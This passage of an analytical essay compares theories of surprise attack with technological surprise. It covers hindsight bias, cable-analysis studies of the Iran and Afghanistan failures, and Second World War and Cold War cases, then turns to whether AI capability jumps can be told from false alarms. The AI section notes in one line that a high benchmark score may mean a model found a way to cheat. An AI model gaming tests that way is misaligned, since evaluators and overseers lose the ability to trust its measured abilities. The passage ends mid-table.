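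Psychologists disagree about how general hindsight bias is. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. One, with 890 participants, succeeded. The other two failed, including one in Brazil with 431 participants. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people who had learned the outcomes rated them as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before. Their memory of what they had expected was the only measure that shifted towards the outcome.

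It is also unclear whether people can correct for the bias. In the experiment with the 60.7% figure, participants who answered first in hindsight lowered their estimates from 58.9% to 49.2% when they got foresight instructions. But the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes experiments in which people who had been warned about such biases still could not overcome them. Adjusting one number on request is presumably easier than recovering how several thousand reports looked to someone who did not know the outcome. Meuer (2022) found that the bias also gets into written accounts, based on a study of 40 Wikipedia articles and experiments in which people wrote or edited articles. These findings are reason to distrust a historian who calls the signs obvious, but they do not show that the historian is wrong.

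### Sixty thousand cables

One way to avoid a historian's hindsight bias is to have a computer pick out unusual reports, using the same rule for quiet years and for the period before a crisis. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026) tried this on declassified State Department cables from 1973 to 1979 in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*.

They chose two events that surprised Washington. In February 1979 the government of the Shah of Iran, a close American ally, fell after a year of protests, though in May 1977 the State Department had thought him stronger at home than at any time in his 26-year rule. In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. American analysts had watched Soviet involvement grow but expected it to keep growing gradually. The researchers compared the lead-up to these events with the years from 1973 to the mid-1970s, when analysts raised no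 alarm, and counted those years as a success.

The researchers collected 15,684 cables about Afghanistan and 45,385 about Iran, and kept 14,202 and 31,326 after removing duplicates and damaged texts. A language model turned each cable into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For example, a sentence about a king celebrating lies near one about the queen's birthday and far from one about liking bananas.

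The researchers then looked for outliers, which stood in for Wohlstetter's signals. They took 90 days of cables at a time (on average about 515 for Afghanistan and 1,250 for Iran), compressed each embedding to five numbers, and grouped similar cables together. Cables that belonged to no group were outliers. Which cables end up as outliers depends on settings such as how close two cables must be to count as neighbours, so the researchers tried nine combinations and kept only cables that were outliers in at least three.

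They also tested the idea of "connecting the dots", a phrase that became popular after the official inquiry into the September 2001 attacks. The idea is that reports which reveal little separately may together amount to a warning. For each 30-day period, they calculated the cables' average embedding and how widely the cables were spread around it. They treated a sudden change in either as a change point, which suggests that the subject of the traffic had shifted.

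Outliers were slightly more frequent in the first half of the period than in the second, but change points became more frequent as the crises approached. In the Afghan cables, one appeared around the end of 1976 under every setting, another about a year later, and more towards 1979. The Iranian cables had four to eight change points, depending on the setting, with noticeable shifts from late 1977. The researchers thought these shifts were no larger than earlier fluctuations. They concluded that analysts had faced a steady flow of ambiguous information, and that the First Law does not hold uniformly.

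This result is discouraging for anyone who hoped to give warning by counting outliers. If outliers are as common in quiet years as before a crisis, their likelihood ratio is 1, and an analyst learns nothing from seeing one. If they are slightly more common in quiet years, seeing one should make her very slightly less worried.

### Is an unusual cable a signal?

Kern and colleagues acknowledge that diplomatic cables are only one of the sources an analyst would have used, and that they cover trade and culture as well as security. One strong outlier, from 1974, concerned a request for American tests on Afghan apricots. The researchers ran no significance tests because nobody can say on what date success turned into failure. That is a fair reason, but it leaves no way to tell whether "slightly more frequent" is more than chance. They also describe the share of outliers as lower before the failures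 in one passage and as roughly constant in another. Change points are even rarer than outliers. Six or seven years contain only about 80 periods of 30 days, and an apparent rise among four to eight change points could easily be luck.

The method may also have produced the pattern. A cable is an outlier only if few others in the same 90 days resemble it. If one diplomat in Kabul mentions Soviet troops, his cable stands out, but if 60 cables mention them, they form a group and none is an outlier. So as a crisis became the main subject of the traffic, one would expect fewer outliers about it and more change points. The researchers found this pattern and called it an apparent paradox.

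Wohlstetter used "signals" to mean evidence of what the enemy was about to do, and such evidence can look ordinary. Toyoda's request for a map of the ships in Pearl Harbor arrived among similar requests about other ports, and a computer might well have grouped it with them. An unusual report can also be irrelevant, like the one about the apricots, or misleading. Many of the outliers close to the Soviet invasion were optimistic about Soviet restraint. History Lab, the Columbia University project that supplied the cables, met a similar difficulty when it searched them for sudden bursts of traffic. Its *Machine Made History* notes that a spike may only mean that a diplomat was clearing his inbox before a holiday.

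Whether a cable counts as signal or noise also depends on how far ahead one looks. Some Afghan outliers from 1974 and 1975 concerned Soviet influence in the army and the instability of the government of President Daoud, who had seized power in 1973. Kern and colleagues think analysts were right not to raise the alarm, because no collapse followed in the mid-1970s. But in April 1978 Afghan communists overthrew and killed Daoud, so cables that were noise to someone looking one year ahead were strategic warning to someone looking four years ahead.

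The study is therefore a good test of whether strange reports suddenly increase before a surprise, and it gives that claim no support. It does not test whether a few good reports were somewhere in the traffic. The First Law requires only that, so comparing the numbers of outliers could hardly refute it.

Another study of the cables, *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019), tested whether the people who sent them could tell which would matter. It covered 1,952,029 cables from the same years, of which government historians later chose 1,723, or 0.09%, for the official record of American foreign policy. The researchers scored every cable using marks its sender had attached, such as its secrecy and whether it needed high-level attention. The score separated chosen from unchosen cables well when there were equal numbers of each. In the full collection, where unchosen cables outnumbered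 chosen ones by more than 1,100 to 1, even the highest-scoring cables were only about four percentage points more likely to be chosen than the lowest-scoring.

A computer model did better than the senders' marks. Researchers trained it on the text and markings of cables from 1973 to 1978, then tested it on those from 1979. It identified 27 of the cables that historians later chose, with 173 false alarms, while the senders' marks identified 17, with 753 false alarms. Even so, about six in seven of the model's selections were wrong. Historical importance is not the same as warning, since historians may choose a cable because it records a negotiation well. But as in the earlier monthly example, false alarms outnumber correct selections because the thing to be found is rare.

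### The Iranian cables and their tone

Connelly, Hicks and colleagues (2021), in *New evidence and new methods for analyzing the Iranian revolution*, used cables from the same archive to study how American officials reported the Shah's troubles. They combined close reading of memoirs and documents with measurements of the cables' volume and tone. They found that officials in Iran reported the protests but did not stress their seriousness until too late, while officials in Washington were distracted by other events.

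This is compatible with Kern's result, since a cable about a protest that reads much like last month's will not be an outlier. But it gives a different picture of the failure from Wohlstetter's or Levite's. The reports were on the right subject and reached the right capital, but the people who wrote them gave them too little weight. It is harder to say whether they should have known better, because only someone who knows when the Shah fell can judge what was "too late".

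Other accounts also suggest that the evidence became clear only in the autumn of 1978. *Policy Perception and Misperception*, an article from the Marine Corps University, describes American intelligence on Iran as severely lacking from the summer of 1977 until then. The CIA's *Analysis of NFAC's Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis*, an internal review, finds it unsurprising that the agency's analysts did not recognise the danger before early November. The reviewer still thought that better methods would have improved their chances of noticing sooner that some of the evidence contradicted their beliefs. On 9 November the American ambassador sent a telegram, "Thinking the Unthinkable", about the Shah's possible fall. The signs stood out by then, but the Shah left Iran about ten weeks later, so there was little time to change a policy that had relied on him for 25 years.

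### Ukraine in 2022 and Israel in 2023

In two recent cases, some of the warnings were on record before the event, so historians do not have to rely on people's memories of what they had expected. US intelligence agencies told American leaders that Russia could invade Ukraine in February 2022 and that Putin would decide at the last minute. The Biden administration believed the warning, but the French and German governments did not. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began.

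*Beyond the binary* (Ikani, 2025) attributes much of the disbelief in the American warnings to the false American claims about Iraq's weapons two decades earlier and to Washington's surprise at the fall of Kabul in 2021. A sceptical French official was therefore reasoning roughly as Laplace's rule recommends. The case shows that signs of an attack can be clear enough for a government to describe it in detail beforehand, and that governments may still disagree about those signs when they judge the source differently. It does not show how often this happens, and a fair count of American warnings would have to include Iraq.

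Before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel had other warnings besides the captured plan and the analyst's July report. Wirtz describes a steady stream of reports from border monitors, who saw Hamas studying the fortifications and rehearsing ways to breach them. Senior officers received reports of unusual activity but took it for ordinary terrorism. Egypt reportedly warned Israel some days before the attack. Meanwhile, Hamas confined its planning to couriers and secure landlines, and on lines that Israel was monitoring it talked about a decision not to renew hostilities.

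Wirtz thinks that Israel had many accurate signals, and he may be right. But he was writing within months of the Hamas attack, when investigators were looking for people who had given warning, and nobody had published a count of the alarming plans and reports that had not been followed by an attack. If Hamas rehearsed in most months of that year, a report of a rehearsal was almost no help in predicting the date. It was still good evidence that Hamas was preparing for a large attack, and the army could have acted on that without knowing the date. Wirtz reports that the army apparently had no plan for responding to such an attack. A former national security adviser, Yaakov Amidor, explained that "the army does not prepare itself for things it thinks are impossible".

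Ikani objects to calling such cases simply successes or failures, because a warning can fail in one respect and succeed in another. She grades each warning on three dimensions: whether analysts judged the threat accurately and in time, whether the warning reached the people who could act, and whether they took it seriously. Each dimension has five grades, from full success to complete failure. The first three rows of the table give her own grades. The other three apply her criteria to Ukraine and Israel, using her account and Wirtz's.

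| Case | Analysis | Communication | Leaders' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, Britain | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
| Russian annexation of Crimea in 2014, European Union | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |
| Ukraine 2022, Washington | Full success | Full success | Full success |
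| Ukraine 2022, Paris and Berlin | Significant failure | Full success | Significant failure |
| 7 October 2023, Israel | Significant failure | Moderate | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because Wirtz did not know whether civilian leaders had seen the captured plan. The 2016 case is the best argument for separate grades. American agencies knew by 2015 that Russian hackers had entered the Democratic Party's computers, and had correctly identified the group. But when an FBI agent phoned the party's national committee in September 2015, the operator transferred him to a general help desk, and the committee did not cooperate fully with the FBI until June 2016. Because the signs had stood out, a single label of failure would lead reformers to fix the wrong part of the process.

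Only the first of Ikani's dimensions is relevant to whether the signs stood out, and grades on that dimension still depend on the outcome. If Putin had changed his mind in the last week, the American warning would have looked as false as the warnings of Hitler's postponed attacks did by the spring of 1940.

### What a forward-looking test would need

Kern and colleagues suggest an experiment in which one group of analysts would secretly mark signals or connect dots in advance, while another group would judge the same material without those concepts. The researchers would then see whether the first group did better. They are not sure this is feasible.

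Whoever ran such a test would have to fix the question before anyone read a report, for example whether a country's government will fall by force within a year. Otherwise the analysts could count the Daoud cables as either a success or a failure. They would also have to follow every country in some group, including the quiet ones, which are needed to calculate the false-alarm rate. And they would have to state probabilities and seal them. Writing predictions down may not prevent hindsight bias. Rubin quotes psychologists who ran the first test of whether registering a study's predictions in advance protects against it, and who found no support for the idea. But sealed forecasts would let a scorer check the predictions without relying on anyone's memory.

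Old archives are easier to use, and training a model on earlier years to test it on a later one, as Risi and colleagues did, is a sensible precaution, but it does not remove hindsight altogether. The historians who chose the important cables knew what had happened next, just as any analyst who now reads cables from Tehran in 1978 knows that the Shah fell. A language model trained on modern text may also have absorbed this knowledge.

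The largest obstacle is that there are so few events. Suppose researchers track 100 countries for five years, which gives 2,000 quarters, and an upheaval follows 1% of them, or 20. Suppose also that unusual reports come before 12 of the 20 upheavals and appear in 40% of quiet quarters. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which raises the probability of an upheaval from 1% to about 1.5%. But with only 20 events, the true share of upheavals preceded by unusual reports could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 2. Since a ratio of 1 would mean the reports have no predictive value, five years of data would not show whether they are useful.

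Keeping forecasts secret prevents a government from spoiling the test by acting on a warning. But if the analysts put a high probability on a massacre, the researchers could not decently withhold that forecast.

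## Does a theory of surprise attack fit technology?

Nearly all the cases behind these theories involve an enemy who decided to strike on a particular day. A new technology may have no enemy behind it and no specific arrival date. Handel, who set out the five paradoxes about attacks, also wrote about new weapons in a 1987 essay, *Technological Surprise in War*. It opens with a quotation about inventors who do not know what soldiers want, and soldiers who do not know what science could do for them.

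### Handel on new weapons

Handel defines technological surprise as the advantage one side gains in a war by using a new weapon, or a known weapon in a new way, against an enemy who does not know about it or has no countermeasure ready. *Technological Surprise and Resilience in Military Systems* (Kott, 2018) retells two of his examples. In 1943 the Germans introduced a new weapon, a torpedo that steered towards the noise of a ship. In North Africa in 1941, they used a known weapon, their 88 mm anti-aircraft gun, against British tanks, and the British took months to find out. The British had excellent anti-aircraft guns of their own, but regimental customs kept them from using these against tanks.

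Kam made a similar distinction, according to *On Flexibility* (2011), Meir Finkel's book about how armies recover from surprise. Victims may not know of an innovation, as the Americans did not know of the torpedoes Japan used at Pearl Harbor, or they may know of it but misjudge its effect, as Israel misjudged how Egypt would use the Sagger, a Soviet anti-tank missile, in 1973.

The advantage lasts until the victim finds a countermeasure. British engineers quickly improved a device that ships towed to set off the noise-seeking torpedoes harmlessly. Soviet forces in Afghanistan needed about 18 months to adapt to the American Stinger missiles that guerrillas began firing at their helicopters in 1986. Kott blames the delay partly on junior officers who were not used to acting on their own initiative. In his account, an army that recovers begins by noticing that something new is hurting it. It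 then limits its losses, often by retreating, while it looks for the weapon's weakness. Finally, it spreads the tactic or device that works to every unit.

An attacker should wait to use a new weapon until he has enough copies, and enough people trained to exploit the result. Suppose each copy destroys one extra enemy aircraft a month, and the enemy needs four months to find a countermeasure however many copies he meets. Fifty copies will destroy 200 aircraft and 500 will destroy 2,000, but the enemy learns the secret either way. Britain first used tanks on the Somme in September 1916, when it had fewer than fifty, and did not attack with them in hundreds until Cambrai, more than a year later. But waiting is risky, because the enemy may discover the secret or invent the same thing.

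Technological advantages vary a good deal in how long they last. Brow (2017), in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, a thesis for the US Air University, compared early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth aircraft. He found that the advantage from radar was short, the American lead in atomic weapons relatively short, and the lead in stealth long. However, the United States designed stealth to beat the Soviet Union and then used it mainly against much weaker opponents, such as Iraq in 1991, so the lead may have lasted as much because of those opponents as because of the technology. Brow also noted that once a country uses a technology, others learn at least that it is feasible.

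### An attack and a technology compared

A foreign leader can order an attack or call it off overnight, which is why Wohlstetter sympathised with analysts who would not commit themselves. A capability takes years to build, and a government that has finished a reactor will still have it next month. Evidence that a stage is complete therefore stays valid, and each completed stage leaves less to do. Finkel considers technological surprise the type that depends least on reading the enemy's intentions, so one might expect it to be easier to warn of.

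He nevertheless thinks it quite likely, because armies must plan their forces years ahead, against weapons the enemy may not have designed yet. Those designs also depend on what the enemy sees the other side doing. Finkel quotes Schelling's remark that Soviet military requirements in the mid-1960s would result partly from Soviet programmes of the late 1950s, because the Americans would have reacted to those programmes. Intentions matter after all when looking far ahead, because a capability ten years away depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

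A technology usually lacks an arrival date, too. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that almost 70 years passed between Edison's light bulb and most American households having electric light. A maker of oil lamps warned in 1880 could have waited ten years, decided that the warning was a false alarm, and still lost his business to electric light later. Calculating hit rates and false-alarm rates requires knowing whether the event happened in each period. For a slow change, both rates depend on when the scorer stops counting.

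An attacker creates some of the noise to mislead a particular victim. With technology, most of the misleading evidence comes from people who believe their claims or have something to sell. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that many supposed breakthroughs are hype, and that at the moment of discovery a real one can be hard to distinguish from an error. In 1982 a researcher proposed prions, infectious agents that contain no genetic material. That proposal contradicted accepted science, as did cold fusion, the claim that atomic nuclei could fuse at ordinary temperatures. An analyst who simply followed expert opinion would have dismissed both, correctly for cold fusion but wrongly for prions.

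Technical claims are easier to check than predictions of an attack, because scientists can repeat an experiment, as many laboratories did with cold fusion, but nobody can repeat a foreign leader's decision. People who sincerely exaggerate a technology's promise also don't tailor their claims to deceive whoever is evaluating them. If one in twenty such claims has held up in the past, one in twenty is a fair prior for the next. Egypt's harmless exercises, by contrast, were a bad guide to the exercise of October 1973 because Egypt had used them to mislead Israel.

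Deception is still a factor in technological competition. Finkel reports that Handel divided deception into hiding strength, as Germany did before 1933, and exaggerating it, as Hitler and Mussolini did later in the 1930s. A company has reasons to do both at once, hiding its work from competitors and exaggerating it to investors.

A technology can also surprise people by failing. *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* (Tracy, 2026) studies four Russian weapons that debuted in the war in Ukraine: two hypersonic missiles, a ballistic missile and a glide bomb. Expectations had been too high for some and too low for others. After Russia used each weapon, commentators in NATO countries came to describe it as fairly normal. Tracy also lists predicted revolutions that never came, including a cyberwar revolution and the spread of nuclear weapons through 3-D printing. He advises analysts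 to ask first how a new weapon would perform in current warfare.

Four weapons from one war are a small sample, and Tracy acknowledges that nuclear weapons did not follow the pattern. His advice will probably be right about most weapons, but an analyst who follows it to avoid being misled by exaggerated claims will also underestimate a weapon like the atomic bomb. As with unlikely attacks, the right response depends on the potential damage as well as the probability, so an analyst can call a revolution improbable and still recommend a modest precaution.

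The largest difference between technological surprise and surprise attack is that a technology may have no enemy behind it who chooses when it arrives. An attacker looks for a moment when the defender is unready. Suppose a government is ready in 80 months out of 100. A technology that arrives at random will catch it unready 20% of the time, but an attacker who can see when it is unready will catch it every time. Gat's thirteen successes in thirteen surprise attacks are therefore a poor guide to how often a technology will surprise a government when nobody is timing its arrival. A company launching a product falls between these cases, because it chooses the date to suit its customers and competitors and probably gives little thought to whether officials are ready.

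Warnings about a new technology are also easier to check later than warnings of an attack. An enemy may call off an attack if its target prepares, but inventors do not usually give up because a government has prepared for their technology.

### Known surprises and surprising ones

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, published a study of "capability surprise" that covers much the same ground as the Defense Intelligence Agency's four types of technological surprise. John and Stein, who led the study, divide surprises into two groups in *Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise* (2010). "Known" surprises are the few that the country should have seen coming but did not prepare for. These include space, cyber and nuclear threats, and John and Stein say that preparing for them is difficult and expensive and sometimes goes against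 the organisation's habits. "Surprising" surprises are those that the country might have anticipated but that were buried among hundreds or thousands of other possibilities.

They say the main failure in both groups is deciding which possibilities to act on, rather than imagining them. One of the study's panels thought that armed forces are rarely surprised that a new technology exists, and are more often surprised when an enemy uses an existing one in a new way or finishes an expected one much sooner than anybody thought.

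Betts's theory fits the technological surprises that people foresaw well, since the danger is clear and leaders put off dealing with it. The unforeseen ones resemble Wohlstetter's problem, but the noise consists of other technologies that might have mattered and did not, whereas in 1941 it was misleading reports about one enemy.

Suppose ten of 1,000 possible threats will turn out to be serious, and a good screening method picks out eight of the ten but also wrongly picks out a tenth of the rest. Its list will have 107 entries, of which about one in thirteen is serious. A defence ministry could not build a counter to all of them, but it might pay for a small research project on each and drop most of the projects after a year. An army can't respond to a warning of attack in the same way, by mobilising one-thirteenth of the way and waiting to learn more.

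John and Stein's categories are vulnerable to the hindsight bias shown in the experiments. They drew the categories from a review of surprises over the past century, so they already knew which dangers the country "should have known" about. A list of known surprises made in advance might be much longer, and would include some of Tracy's revolutions that never came.

### Radar-jamming foil

Aircraft can hide from radar by dropping thousands of metal strips, cut to a length that strongly reflects radar waves, which form a cloud that hides the aircraft on the operator's screen. During the Second World War the British called this Window, and the Germans called it Düppel. *Düppel considerations*, an article about the German name, says that the German work dates from 1941 and that mentioning it was totally restricted. By the usual account, Hermann Göring, who commanded the German air force, limited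 the research because he feared Britain would hear about it.

The British government behaved in much the same way. According to Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*, tests had shown by early 1943 that the foil would be highly successful, but ministers feared that Germany would copy it and jam British radar. They did not allow its use until the July 1943 raids on Hamburg, when it was a great success.

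This case had hardly any noise. German scientists knew that foil worked because they had tried it, which gave them good reason to think that British scientists could find out too. A laboratory's own results are evidence about what its rivals may be able to do. Surprise attack has no real equivalent, since a general who thinks of a clever plan learns very little about whether the enemy has adopted it.

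The German leadership failed to make good use of the knowledge. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2018) describes a modified radar, in service by November 1943, that could sometimes distinguish a stationary cloud of foil from moving aircraft. Another version added a sound that let trained operators hear the difference. The first modified radar appeared about four months after Hamburg, although Germany had known about the problem for two years.

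Holding back foil may have been sensible, because the first side to use it would teach the other. But Germany had more to lose from it than Britain. By 1943 the British were sending far more bombers to Germany than the Germans were sending to Britain, and when the Germans did drop foil, StrategyPage says, it worked less well because the Allies had many more fighters to intercept German bombers. Göring's caution was much harder to justify when it slowed work on a defence, although a larger research programme would have been harder to hide. Wohlstetter blamed secrecy for keeping the Purple decrypts from people who could have used them, and in Germany secrecy kept knowledge of the danger from people who could have reduced it.

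### The V-2 rocket

In November 1939 a German physicist anonymously sent the British embassy in Oslo several pages of notes on German weapons research, which mentioned large rockets. According to *The Oslo Report 1939*, most people in British intelligence thought the notes unreliable or even a German deception, because it seemed unlikely that one person could know about so many technical fields. Their suspicion was wrong but reasonable, since the British had few ways in 1939 to tell the notes from a planted document.

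By the spring of 1943, agents, prisoners and aerial photographs had provided evidence of a rocket at Peenemünde, on Germany's Baltic coast. Duncan Sandys, a junior minister whom the government had asked to investigate, concluded that it was real. Lord Cherwell, a physicist and Churchill's closest scientific adviser, doubted it. He suspected that the objects in the photographs were dummies meant to distract from something else, perhaps a pilotless aircraft. A solid-fuel rocket with the necessary range would have been impractically large, and Cherwell assumed that the Germans would use solid fuel, as the British did, when they were in fact using alcohol and liquid oxygen.

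Cherwell was therefore right about the physics of the rocket he had in mind. Zeira made a similar mistake thirty years later, when he correctly worked out what Egypt would need for a war it was no longer planning. Knowing more physics would have helped Cherwell only if it had led him to ask whether German engineers had chosen a different design.

He was also partly right about the alternative. Germany was building a pilotless aircraft, the V-1, which began to hit London in June 1944, three months before the V-2. So some of the reports that confused the argument were true signals of a different weapon. Blum and Paté-Cornell's imaginary analyst had to choose one target for Japan's carriers, but a country can develop two weapons at once, so evidence for the V-1 was not evidence against the V-2.

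Many of those who believed in the rocket were also wrong about its size. They expected it to weigh 60 tons or more and carry a warhead of several tons, but the V-2 weighed about 13 tons and its warhead about one ton. Experts corrected the figures in the summer of 1944 by examining wreckage from test rockets that had come down in Sweden and Poland. That evidence ended the kind of argument between experts that Betts feared a leader could not settle.

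The government had acted well before that. British bombers attacked Peenemünde in August 1943, while Cherwell still had doubts. The raid was expensive, but it did not require certainty, and it could not start a war because Britain and Germany were already fighting one. Even a new weapon with no countermeasure may not be decisive. No defence could stop a V-2 in flight, and V-2s killed more than 2,700 people in Britain, but they were too inaccurate and too few to change the course of the war.

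### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that this was "at least five years earlier" than intelligence estimates had anticipated, citing a July 1948 memorandum from the director of the CIA to the president. The text in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* does not support the figure. CIA analysts gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, less than four years after the actual test, and mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a bomb was even "remotely possible", about ten months after it.

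Some Americans had expected to keep the lead for longer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years. But the CIA's own dates, set out in a study that the CIA later published on its failure, were closer:

| Date of estimate | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 1950 | No single date; range of 1950–53 |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951 | None given; doubtful before 1953 |
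| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The last row is from five days before the test. According to the CIA's study, the estimates had become more precise but less accurate. The analysts' first estimate, a simple range, came within about four months of the actual date.

The smaller error is in one way more serious. An analyst's most probable date can reasonably be four years wrong if she has said that the range is wide. But she has in effect ruled out any event that comes before the earliest date she thinks remotely possible.

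The signals included evidence of a finished chemical plant in the Soviet Union with the "earmarks" of one for extracting plutonium. An American estimate from about July 1949, now in the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, mentions this evidence. Its writers allowed for the plant in their earliest date, but added that they might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract, as the Americans had done during the war.

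That was a fair alternative, but the United States had tested its first bomb only about seven months after it began extracting plutonium on a large scale. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 10% chance of a Soviet bomb within a year, and that she was four times as likely to see signs of a finished plant if the bomb was coming that soon than if it was not. Seeing those signs would raise her estimate to about 31%. She could still name 1953 as the most probable year, and a president who saw only that date would not know that her estimate had changed. Naval analysts in 1941 had reported the most likely target in much the same way.

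In the 1948 memorandum, the CIA also told the president that top Soviet leaders had been alarmed in mid-1947 by slow work on the Soviet bomb. Even if true, this was misleading, since an unhappy dictator is likely to put more resources into a project. The Americans also did not yet know that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on their bomb, had given its design to Moscow. Levite and Kahn would call this a failure of collection, with good reason, because no analysis of uranium supplies could reveal how much time a stolen design had saved.

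Collection after the test went much better. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* describes how officials such as Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a way to detect Soviet tests to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor", and how an interim detection network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949. On 9 September, eleven days after the test, the CIA's director gave President Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific, with an atomic explosion in Asia as the first hypothesis.

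Although the director's report would have been useless as a warning of an attack, it still had value as notice of a technology, because the Soviet Union needed time to turn one successful test into a stock of bombs and the means to deliver them. The first firm signal of a capability can come after the surprise but before most of the danger. Langan Riekhof and Lin include the test among the influences that led the United States to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

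### Sputnik

In the summer of 1955 the United States announced that it would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme due to start in July 1957. Within days the Soviet Union said it would do the same. In June 1957 a Soviet magazine for radio amateurs published the frequencies on which the satellite would transmit. In August Moscow announced that it had tested a missile with intercontinental range, which meant it had a rocket powerful enough to launch a satellite. It launched Sputnik on 4 October.

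The signals could hardly have been better, and specialists were not much surprised that the launch took place. It did surprise much of the American public, who regarded the Soviet Union as technically backward and could take its announcements as propaganda, which they often were. Sputnik weighed about 84 kilograms, some eight times as much as the satellite the Americans were preparing, so even people who had believed the announcement learned something from the launch.

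A May 1955 policy paper for the National Security Council had also warned officials of the reaction, predicting that the first country to launch a satellite would gain considerable prestige. The Eisenhower administration approved a satellite programme but did not treat it as a race, and it underestimated how much other people would care. Lehman (2016), in *"Sputnik-like" Events*, calls Sputnik primarily a technology demonstration, which nevertheless humiliated a superpower and set off an enormous technological competition.

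Wohlstetter's theory explains very little of the surprise over Sputnik, since the signal was neither hidden nor ambiguous. Betts's theory fits better, because leaders heard the warning and decided that being second was acceptable. They may have been right on military grounds, since Sputnik could only transmit a radio signal and did no damage, and the first American satellite followed within four months.

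After Sputnik, many Americans overestimated Soviet strength instead. Encouraged by Khrushchev's boasts about his rockets, they came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead. Finkel gives the missile gap as one of Handel's examples of exaggerated strength. In signal detection terms, the surprise had lowered the threshold at which people accepted evidence of Soviet strength, which an opponent who wanted to look strong could exploit.

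### Which claims survive

Wohlstetter's account of competing explanations applies to technology almost unchanged. The plutonium plant might have been empty and the rocket might have been a dummy, and a careful reader could not have told from either report alone. Her complaint about secrecy also applies, as the German work on foil shows. Kam's account of how a conception survives contrary evidence fits Cherwell about as well as it fits Zeira.

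The cry-wolf effect becomes easier to reason about if the false alarms come mostly from enthusiasts, because an agency can then list every technology it has warned about, wait, and work out what share mattered, as Laplace's rule requires. It would have to decide beforehand how long to wait and what counts as mattering, or the lamp maker's problem will return. It would also have to separate sincere claims from those made by rivals or companies with a reason to mislead.

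Betts's explanation of delay needs more adjustment. Paying for research rarely provokes an invasion, so leaders have fewer good reasons to wait, and they can start with a small sum. But they also have no deadline, and waiting another year will seem as harmless to them as waiting another day seemed to the leaders Grabo described. The harm from waiting appears later. The National Academies committee observed in 2026 that a country surprised by a technology has to hurry its countermeasures, which makes mistakes more likely.

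Dahl's requirement for precise, tactical intelligence fits technology badly. The nearest equivalent of a tip about the place and date of an attack is a working demonstration. The Germans saw foil work in their own tests and did not prepare, while the British bombed Peenemünde on much vaguer evidence. When a technology takes ten years to counter, a government that waits for a demonstration may start too late. General warning has to be enough to start work, even though Dahl found that it rarely prevents attacks.

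Handel's paradoxes about risk and about successful warnings fail when nobody is choosing the moment to strike. Dismissing a technology or preparing for it then doesn't change how likely it is to appear. This argument is mainly logical, because foil, the V-2, the Soviet bomb and Sputnik all came from hostile governments and so don't test it. Where a rival watches and reacts, both paradoxes can still apply, but more slowly. For example, if a country prepares so well for a weapon that its rival never builds it, the people who warned about the weapon will seem to have been wrong.

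## Can an AI capability jump be told from false alarms?

Companies and outside testers publish scores for most important new models, often on the day of release, so analysts watching for an AI capability jump have evidence of a kind that naval analysts in 1941 lacked. But an unusually high score, like the reports that reached Washington before Pearl Harbor, can have several explanations. The model may be much more capable than its predecessors, the testers may have run it with more helpful software, the test may contain errors, or the model may have found a way to cheat.

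### Which evidence moves first

The earliest evidence ought to be compute, the processing power used to train and run models. A developer has to order chips and find electricity well before it can train a larger model, and a data centre is hard to hide.

Yet an agency that tracked only compute, for example through chip orders, would probably have missed one of the most important changes of 2026, faster AI research and development (R&D) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from August to October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own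 development?*, METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and they attributed most of the speed-up to AI systems helping with the research.

People inside an AI company notice a capability jump first, but they can sincerely exaggerate it. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the company's. Staff could honestly report a 12-fold gain even if the company sped up much less. If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and the other half no faster, the whole takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of the time it used to, and the company works about 1.8 times as fast.

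Outside testers sometimes see a model before the public does. METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, dates the model's release to 9 July, 13 days later. That may be enough time for a company to patch its software, but not for a government to change a policy.

Most evidence of a capability jump arrives with the release or after it. Benchmarks score a model on a fixed set of tasks. Time horizons measure the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time skilled people need. Effects outside the laboratory take longer to appear. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws on its own and that partner organisations were already using it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations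 disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

| Evidence | When it moves | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
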